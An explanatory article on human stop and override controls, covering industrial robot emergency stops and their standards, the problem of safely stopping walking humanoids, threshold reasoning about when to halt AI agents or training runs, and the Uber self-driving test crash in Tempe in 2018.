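# Human stop and override controls in robotics and machine learning: from emergency-stop buttons to pauses in research

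## What a stop or override control consists of

A stop control is any means by which a person can halt a machine, a program, a process or a project. An override is a narrower thing: a person's action replaces the system's own while the activity goes on. Railways, factories and chemical plants had both long before computers. People who build robots and machine-learning systems now face many of the same design questions. (Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples, or from trial and error, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote out.)

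Stop and override controls differ widely in how fast they act and how much they stop. A worker can press the red button on an industrial robot and stop that one machine within moments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) proposed letting any labeler, a person paid to rate or annotate examples from which a model learns, halt the whole training run on seeing the model's output turn bad. A committee that reviews the early results of a medical trial can end the trial for everyone enrolled.

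### Sign, authority and path

It is natural to think of a stop control as a device. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that this is a mistake, because a working button settles very little about who may press it, on what evidence, and what happens next. A complete stop control has five parts:

- the sign that calls for a stop;
- the person with authority to order it;
- the path from that person's decision to the machine;
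- the safe state, meaning the condition in which people must leave the system so that the stop itself does no harm;
- the restart condition, meaning what must be true, and who must agree, before the system runs again.

A diagram from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1996) shows nearly this sequence for machinery. A person notices the need for a stop and triggers it, the stop condition holds until a reset, and only then can the machinery restart.

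Any one part can fail while the others work. At DuPont's La Porte chemical plant in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room. The operators blamed them on a long-standing problem, liquid collecting in a vent pipe, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. Perez uses the case to make the point that a stop mechanism does nothing until somebody reads the warning signs correctly.

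The person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. On an escalator, the law lets anybody press the stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that the authority to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't know they have it.

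The path from a stop control to the machine can include another person. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a London Underground train between stations, it alerts the driver rather than applying the brakes. The driver then decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This design is sensible, but at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. Nobody had told them that the alarm had reached the driver, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

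For AI systems, the ISO/IEC specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) states the same two-way requirement in general terms. A person can control a system only if the system can show that person its state and can accept and carry out their instructions. Instructions enter through a "control point", which may be a switch, a software function or a radio receiver. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state", even if it is behaving well.

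Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part depended on the kind of system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone usually had a practical means to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles and robots, the technical means was mostly missing. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI systems in general, because a stop that comes early enough may leave no incident to report.

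### Safe states, and why "off" is not always one

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system that fails at its job, such as a credit-scoring program that wrongly blocks a loan, has not necessarily entered an unsafe state.

For many machines the safe state is "off", and engineers can then make the design fail-safe, meaning that a failure itself moves the machine toward that state. Chemical plants commonly design their automatic shutdown systems so that a loss of power or signal drives the process to its safe state. Railways applied the idea to communication. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required a driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge on the rail to stop, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

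An emergency stop on a factory machine rarely cuts all the power. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015) requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards, and notes that brakes and magnetic chucks may have to keep running. A magnetic chuck holds the workpiece, which would come loose if the chuck switched off at the wrong moment. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

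Some systems, such as aircraft and pacemakers, have no safe "off" state while they are in use. Engineers call them fail-operational, meaning that they must keep working through a fault, usually by switching to a duplicate part. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. Operators can shut down a chemical plant, but only in a set sequence, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control.

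In the worst example in Perez's collection, a parked freight train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed, killing forty-seven people. An engineer had left the train, which was loaded with crude oil, on a slope above the town on the evening of 5 July 2013. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train began to roll. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

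When someone halts an AI agent (a program that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself), the tasks it has scheduled may still run, and other systems may still act on instructions it has sent.

### Restarting, and the different kinds of stop

Under ISO's rules, an emergency stop holds until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine; someone has to give a separate command to do that. The grounding of the 737 MAX fleet similarly separated lifting the stop from resuming operation. The order set no date for the fleet's return, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying repairs that every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

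Restart conditions are easy to forget. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. As Perez points out, the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume.

What happens at restart also helps distinguish several terms that people use loosely. If an operator pauses a robot arm that is moving a crate, the arm holds its place in the task and can continue from there. If the operator shuts it down, the arm ends its work, ideally after putting the crate down, and must start afresh. "Stop" covers both. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, and it overrides all the machine's other functions to avert or reduce danger. The machine's own safeguards trigger a protective stop automatically, for example when somebody walks through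 a light curtain (a row of beams across an entrance).

In a veto, a person blocks a single movement that the arm's program has proposed, before it happens, and the program must propose something else. In a takeover, the person steers the arm and then hands control back. ISO/IEC treats a takeover as two handovers, one in each direction, and warns that uncertainty can arise on both sides during a handover. In an interruption, a person cuts short what a program is doing while the program is still learning. This needs a separate term because the program may learn something from the interruption.

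### Where a stop can fall in the making of a model

Training turns data into a working model. A modern model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a number called a reward scores what the system has just done, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. A robot's policy might map camera images to arm movements, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to the next word.

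Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Checkpoints give a training run something close to a safe state, because a team that halts the run can resume from the last checkpoint or go back to one saved before the problem began.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages, which in practice overlap:

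1. Developers and data workers collect, clean and label data.
2. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from enormous amounts of that data, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.
3. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, often with rewards based on human ratings.
4. They combine it with other software, such as filters and a chat interface.
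5. They release it.
6. They monitor it and update it.

A person can stop the work at any of these points, but the effect differs. Removing a bad image during data collection keeps it out of every later model. After release, a company that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw access to it, but a company that has published the weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

### When a stop is worth making

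Anyone with authority to stop a system can err by stopping it when nothing is wrong (a needless stop) or by failing to stop it when something is (a missed stop). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

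A simple rule describes the trade-off. Let p be the chance that something is wrong, H the harm that a stop would prevent if so, and C the cost of a needless stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, provided that H already allows for whatever the stop costs when it is warranted. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

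p > C/(C + H)

Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a warranted one prevents 99. The rule then recommends stopping the system once the probability that a stop is warranted reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so a mere suspicion is enough. Nearly all stops made close to that threshold will turn out to be needless, but they aren't evidence of bad judgment, because the person was following the rule.

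If the loss from a needless stop, C, rises from 1 to 11 while H stays at 99, the threshold rises to 10%. Delay also raises the threshold, because a stop prevents less once most of the damage has happened. If C is 1 and a stop would prevent only 9 units of damage, the threshold is again 10%. If it would prevent only 1 unit, the threshold is 50%, and if it would prevent none, there is no reason to stop.

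The rule comes from medicine, where doctors must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Their H corresponds to C here. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the probability and the harm must be independent of each other, which applies to machines too. If "something is wrong" means "the harm occurs", the calculation counts the harm twice.

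People don't do this calculation when their hand is caught in a machine. ISO requires designers to build emergency stops that people can press without having to consider the effects. In terms of the rule, the designer has to make C small and H large in advance, so that almost any worry justifies pressing the button.

Automatic monitors watch a system and raise an alarm, but whether the alarm comes too late can depend partly on which responses are available. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robot arms to test the value of acting on alarms. The researchers saved the state of each run every few steps, then went back to the saved states and tried different responses. They counted a state as recoverable if a response gave it at least a roughly even chance of success. In one group of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a recoverable state when the arm simply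 carried on. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go of any object and drew back. In other conditions, the same script made matters worse.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then worked out when it is worth stopping a run and resetting it. Suppose a share q of runs would fail, and a detector spots all of them immediately but also stops a share f of the good runs. Stopping is worthwhile only if q × H exceeds (1 − q) × f × C, which is the threshold rule applied to many runs together. Here H was just the time saved by abandoning a failing run early, while C included a reset and a whole new attempt. Even this detector would be worth using only if it stopped no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the good runs. A real monitor, tuned to stop about 5% of them, did worse than no monitor. These figures cover only time and resets. When a person is within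 reach of the arm, H is far larger, and far more false alarms are worth tolerating.

The value of a stop also depends on what comes after it. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that an alarm with 90% accuracy can lower an AI agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often a fresh attempt succeeds. For example, if 50 of 100 attempts would fail, the alarm might stop 45 of those and 5 that would have succeeded. Restarting these 50 attempts lowers the success rate by 5 points if fresh attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 if they succeed 80% of the time, because the restarts produce 40 successes and lose 5.

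In real use, people may not know which of these situations they are in. Jain and Vedam examined coding agents' attempts at 19 software problems. With one model, restarting appeared to improve results by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. With a second model, restarting worsened them by 42.29 points. They also made 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting attempts still in progress, and none met the standard of evidence they had set for favouring either choice.

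## Emergency stops on robot arms and walking robots

Most industrial robots are jointed arms bolted to a factory floor. They are comparatively easy to stop because an arm stays in place when its motors are off and its brakes are on. A robot that balances on two legs may well fall over in the same state, so its designers can't simply copy the arm's emergency stop.

### What the red button has to do

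Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Robot arms can trap people because a locked arm keeps holding whatever it has pinned.

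The stop latches, so start commands have no effect on the stopped operations until a person resets the stop by releasing the button. The instructions must tell people to inspect the machine before they release the button.

ISO warns, though, that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against unexpected start-up. Someone who presses the button and then climbs in to clear a jam is relying on everyone else not to release the latch. For that kind of work, the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers to control the power source itself, usually by locking it off and tagging it. In one accident described in OSHA's technical manual, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand.

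Designers also have to decide how much each button stops. ISO's default is for each button to stop the whole machine. On a line where several robots feed one another, halting everything could create new dangers or interrupt production needlessly, so the designer may divide the line into sections. People must then be able to tell which section a button controls, and the division must account for the dangers that somebody standing there could see, hear or smell.

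### Cutting the power, or braking first

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a guide from a maker of motor drives, describes them as follows:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop, because the drive no longer governs how the machine slows down.
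- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control, using the motors, and cuts the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses after assessing the risks. Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts. Category 1 can be better for a fast arm with a heavy load, because powered braking may stop the arm in a shorter distance and with less chance of throwing the load.

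Category 0 and category 1 stops both leave the machine without power. After a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered, and the arm keeps still only while its controller works properly. A fault could set it moving again while somebody is leaning over it. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

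According to OSHA, a category 2 stop can also hold a robot arm in a monitored standstill when a worker steps into an area shared with the robot. The power stays on, which allows a quicker restart and reduces wear on the switches. Leaving it on is tolerable because any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop.

The arm may also restart by itself after a monitored standstill, once its sensors confirm that everyone has left. Automatic restarts need care. In another of OSHA's accidents, a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume its programmed path, and the arm hit the worker. The sensor was working correctly, but a clear beam was not enough to show that the robot could restart safely.

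### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1: Industrial robots* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops. A normal stop is for everyday purposes, such as shutting down at the end of a shift.

This edition is the first to treat the normal stop as a safety function. Matthias Umbreit, a member of standards committees on robotics, gives two reasons for the change in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The European Union's Machinery Directive already required machines to have a normal stop, and a proper everyday stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the most convenient way to halt an arm, people will use it for routine stops, and others will no longer be able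 to take a pressed button as a sign that something is wrong. The normal stop also has to be safe, because a gripper that opens when the arm is stopped at the end of a shift could drop its load on someone.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards, so regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows them has met the legal safety requirements they cover.

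### Keeping the stop apart from the task software

Engineers give a robot arm's emergency stop its own path, separate from the software that controls the arm. That software changes with every new job and can crash or contain mistakes. If the stop were part of it, the stop could fail when the software did.

ISO divides the equipment on this path into input, processing and output. The button is the input, and a safety controller or a simple relay circuit usually does the processing. For the output, Kollmorgen describes two options. A contactor, which is a heavy-duty switch, can disconnect the power, or the drive's own electronics can perform a "safe torque off", which prevents the motor from producing turning force. Neither option depends on the task program. This is especially useful when an arm's movements come from a learned policy, because people can stop the arm without knowing what the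 policy would have done next.

Many other safety functions, such as limits on speed and force, do use software, and somebody has to choose the settings. OSHA suggests that employers check for unnoticed changes by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the settings. If anyone has changed a limit since the last inspection, the checksum will normally be different.

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, from "a" (the lowest) to "e". Each level corresponds to a range for the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, one that would leave the function unable to protect anyone. Level c allows between one and three such failures per million hours of operation (about 114 years), and level d allows at most one.

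The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition assigns a default level to each function. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop needs level d by default, but an emergency stop needs only level c. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. The 2025 edition also sets lower requirements, usually level b, for a new class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard.

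The emergency stop button can be less reliable than the light curtain, probably because people depend on it less often. A curtain across a busy entrance may have to stop the arm dozens of times a day, each time with somebody walking towards the arm. People rarely press the button, and it matters mostly when the other safeguards have missed something.

### The three-position enabling switch

Fences and light curtains don't protect people who work inside them. To program an arm, a worker often stands close to it and uses a handheld control called a teach pendant to move it through the positions it will later repeat. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan that found many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation.

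The pendant therefore has a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder. Both actions stop the arm because a frightened person may either drop what they are holding or clench it. On an older two-position switch, clenching would keep the arm moving. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, allows only three-position switches on robots built since February 2007, but gives no equivalent European rule for older ones.

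To move the robot, the worker must hold the switch in the middle and give a separate movement command. The robot may then move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and presses it. With an enabling switch, the arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch, so a programmer who faints or trips will stop it without deciding to. Tired or slipping hands will cause many needless stops, but each delays the work by only a few seconds. Operators who take over a robot while it gathers training data have a more complicated job, because the robot also learns from their corrections.

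### How far an arm travels before it stops

If an arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second when somebody presses the button, and the signal takes 0.1 seconds to get through the system, the arm travels 0.15 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, or 0.75 metres per second. It therefore travels another 0.30 metres, for a total of 0.45 metres.

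This assumes that the person's hand was already on its way down. If they need one second to notice the danger, decide and reach the button, the arm travels a further 1.5 metres at full speed. The stopping distance is now 1.95 metres, and more than three quarters of it comes from the human reaction. In general:

distance = speed × (reaction time + system delay + half the braking time)

Better brakes would make little difference here, because the arm would travel 1.65 metres before they engaged. Lowering the speed helps much more. At the programming limit of 250 millimetres per second, with the same delay, braking time and one-second reaction, the arm would travel about 0.33 metres, which gives a person some chance of getting out of the way.

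A light curtain takes the human reaction out of the calculation. Engineers then need to work out how far from the danger to put it, so that the machine has stopped before anybody can reach the moving parts. The current standard for this is ISO 13855, which ISO revised in 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives its formula:

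S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the person breaks the beam until the machine has stopped. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for people reaching over, through or under the curtain's field, as the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation explains. Z is any extra distance the application needs.

For the arm above, T is 0.5 seconds if the 0.1-second delay includes the curtain's response. Engineers commonly use 1.6 metres per second for a walking person, so K × T is 0.8 metres. If D<sub>DS</sub> were 0.2 metres and Z were 0.1 metres, the curtain would have to be 1.1 metres from the danger. The 2024 edition also requires designers to allow for any movement of the danger point towards the person after the beam breaks. If the arm were swinging towards the entrance, its 0.45 metres of travel would increase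 the required distance to 1.55 metres.

These figures hold only while the brakes perform as they did when measured. ISO 10218 now includes safety functions that limit an arm's stopping time and distance, and a compulsory method for measuring both. OSHA advises employers to keep checking them after installation.

Nobody could do the same calculation for a hand-pressed stop, because T would have to include the reaction time of a bystander, who might take one second or ten, or might not be looking. For this reason, ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. In one accident described by OSHA, a worker walked into the space around a robot in automatic operation and was pinned between the back of the arm and a post. OSHA lists inadequate fencing, which let the worker in without triggering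 a protective stop, among the possible causes.

The button is still useful because it covers events that the safeguards can't detect, such as a part working loose, and can limit an injury that has already begun.

Safeguards can also limit a robot's speed without stopping it. OSHA describes robots that slow down when a person enters an outer zone and stop only if the person comes closer. Others work slowly and gently enough that contact shouldn't injure anyone, with sensors that stop the arm when it touches something. In all these designs, the arm is safe once it has stopped.

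### Robots that fall when the power is cut

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents data on more than 160 humanoid models, collected for a study group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. On average, these robots are 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms. Some have wheels, but a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so it falls if its power is cut.

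If a robot of average height (1.63 metres) toppled like a stiff, uniform pole pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the ground at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63), or about 6.9 metres per second, more than four times the speed of the arm in the example above. A real robot might buckle at the knees and land less hard, but it could still trap a small child or a pet beneath it.

Locking a humanoid's joints doesn't solve the problem. Prather and Keller note that "braked and powered off" is a very conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but engineers must assume that a humanoid frozen in the same way is unstable, because it might have been in the middle of a step.

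A power cut also undermines ISO's aim that people should be able to press an emergency stop without considering the effects. If pressing the button drops a 66-kilogram machine, a worker has to think about who is standing next to the robot and which way it is leaning. Under the threshold rule, the harm from a needless stop is no longer small, so a vague worry may not justify one.

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", Tech Briefs (2025) reported. She also said no humanoid was yet safe enough to share a space with people, even if they never handled the same object. At the same event, her company's robot, Digit, was moving containers in its own confined area.

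### What existing standards leave out

Prather and Keller found that nearly all existing robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable at rest. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers some arms on mobile platforms but excludes the hazards that come from their mobility. The separation formula doesn't help either, because it comes from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which doesn't apply to gravity falls. Prather and Keller found one standard that could include legged robots, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, but it covers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

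ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation, and national standards bodies still had to vote on a later version before publication.

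Once finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home, shop or hospital ward. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A planned second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

Some of the people writing these rules work for companies that will have to follow them. Tech Briefs names Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics among the leaders of the US delegation, and Vicentini also co-wrote the IEEE study group's chapter on stability. Few others know as much about how these robots fall, but both companies have an interest in rules that let humanoids work among people.

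### Ways to stop without a dangerous fall

The most direct remedy is a controlled descent, in which the robot keeps its power long enough to sit, kneel or lie down. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues for this in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. He writes that a category 0 stop can make matters worse on a walking humanoid because the robot can no longer catch itself.

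A descent may need several movements, which could themselves be dangerous. A robot that throws out an arm or takes a sudden step to keep its balance might hit the person it was trying to avoid. Prather and Keller point out that this conflicts with the usual rule that a stop must introduce no new hazards. They want future standards to specify which recovery movements are acceptable in which surroundings.

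Another approach is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in its direction of travel. When somebody approaches, the robot plants both feet and stays nearly still, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. They offer this as an illustration, not as a recommended standard.

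The zone would be large. For a robot of average height, the circle alone covers about 8.3 square metres. If the robot takes one second to settle into its stance, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.6 metres closer in that time, so the robot has to detect them from about 3.2 metres away. In a warehouse aisle, a robot that stopped whenever anyone came that close would be idle for much of the day.

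To avoid this, Bivans wants robots to slow down, change route or pause before resorting to a full stop. The size of the safety zone would depend on the robot's speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the friction of the floor. A controller for the whole site could slow the robots in a crowded area, and a robot about to lose its balance could send a warning to devices worn by people nearby.

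Fixed arms that slow down as people approach already work on a similar principle, but Bivans's version needs far more information, much of it sent over wireless links. Bivans, whose company is in the robot safety business, gives no test results in his article, so it is hard to tell how often such a system would choose the right response.

Prather and Keller also list physical measures, including airbags, soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. These are less ambitious, but some of them work even when the robot's software fails. A gantry can hold up an unpowered robot, though it confines the robot to the area beneath it.

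### Can people trust a stop that needs working software?

A serious objection to controlled descent is that it needs sensors, an accurate estimate of how the robot is moving, a plan and motors that carry it out, while a power cut needs little more than a switch that opens. If somebody presses the button because the balance software has gone wrong, the controlled descent still depends on that software.

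It is also hard to say how reliable such a stop is. Performance levels are based on failures per hour, which suits switches and relays, but Prather and Keller explain that whether a robot keeps its balance depends on what it is doing, what it is carrying and how hard something has pushed it. A robot can fall over even when every component is working. They found no standard tests of how well a balance safety function works, and note that learned policies make a robot's behaviour even harder to assess.

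One reply is that a controlled descent can protect people better than a power cut, even though it is much less reliable. An emergency stop that cuts the power will almost certainly do so, but the robot will then probably fall. Suppose a controlled descent works 95 times in 100 and a power cut always ends in a fall. Over 100 stops, the descent would lead to 5 falls and the power cut to 100. This comparison assumes that a failed descent is no worse than an ordinary fall.

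A walking robot that is thrashing about could do more damage with its motors running than it would by collapsing. A time limit would reduce this danger, and category 1 stops, which wenglor describes as cutting the power after a delay, already allow for one. The robot would have, say, two seconds to get down, and then a separate timer would cut the power whether or not it had succeeded. The timer could be as simple and as independent of the task software as the stop on a fixed arm. In two seconds, though, a faulty robot walking at one metre per second could cover two metres. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but give a healthy robot less time to kneel.

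Another reply, proposed by Prather and Keller, is to test the behaviour directly by pushing robots off balance and recording how often they recover, how hard they hit the ground and what position they end up in. If a robot were claimed to fall away from people, tests would have to show that it could fall in a chosen direction. In conditions where tests had not shown this, the robot would use a different safe state.

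Tests like these would give buyers and regulators measurements, but there are far more combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance than anyone could try. Prather and Keller accept that nobody has yet proved that good results in set tests carry over to real work. Until somebody does, the surest protection is to keep people and walking robots apart, as Agility did at its booth, but this severely limits a machine whose main selling point is that it can work in places built for people.

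## Self-driving cars: test drivers, remote staff and cars that stop themselves

A self-driving car is easier to halt than a walking robot because it doesn't fall over when it stops. But nobody can fence it off from the public, and it is a hazard if it stops in a traffic lane. Developers have relied on test drivers, remote staff and the driving software itself to stop the car when something goes wrong, and all three have failed on public roads.

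### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a test driver in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

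Uber's software was steering, accelerating and braking by itself along a mapped route. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | The test driver looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she has put her phone. |
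| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object. The software assumes it is stationary. |
| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary. |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
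| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path. The software registers an emergency and holds back from braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The test driver looks up. |
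| 0.2 | The one-second delay ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The test driver turns the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles per hour. |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had 4.4 seconds of data before it registered an emergency, but whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It therefore could not detect that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

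### How the driver became the only stop control

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, which they called "action suppression", because they worried about false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking above 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It then waited, to check whether the hazard was real and to let the driver take over, but it did not alert the driver that the wait had begun.

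After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software registered the emergency, and it covered about 19 of those metres during the one-second wait. According to the Tempe police, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres, but Uber's software wasn't allowed to brake that hard. Immediate full braking might not have stopped the car in time, because brakes take a moment to build up force, but the car would have hit her far more slowly.

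The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing competing commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, the factory system avoided the collision, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

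In effect, Uber had set up its software to avoid needless stops and left the driver to stop the car when the software failed to. She could take control at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and even unbuckling her seat belt would have disengaged the software. But she had no sign that she needed to act except what she could see through the windscreen.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

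The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap and lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel half a kilometre at the speed limit.

The NTSB named the test driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. It cited evidence of the same problem in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. Research going back to 1982 has found that people are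 worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its human supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain.

This makes sense from the supervisor's point of view. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Almost every time she checked the road, she would have found the check unnecessary. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but on most trips that effort made no difference.

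Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from its in-car cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

An earlier moment in the same trip gives a rough idea of how long a takeover takes. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is only one case, and it wasn't an emergency. But if she had again needed three seconds, and then room to brake hard, the alert would have had to sound about four seconds before impact. At that point the software was still treating the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path, so an alert that depended on the same software couldn't have come early enough.

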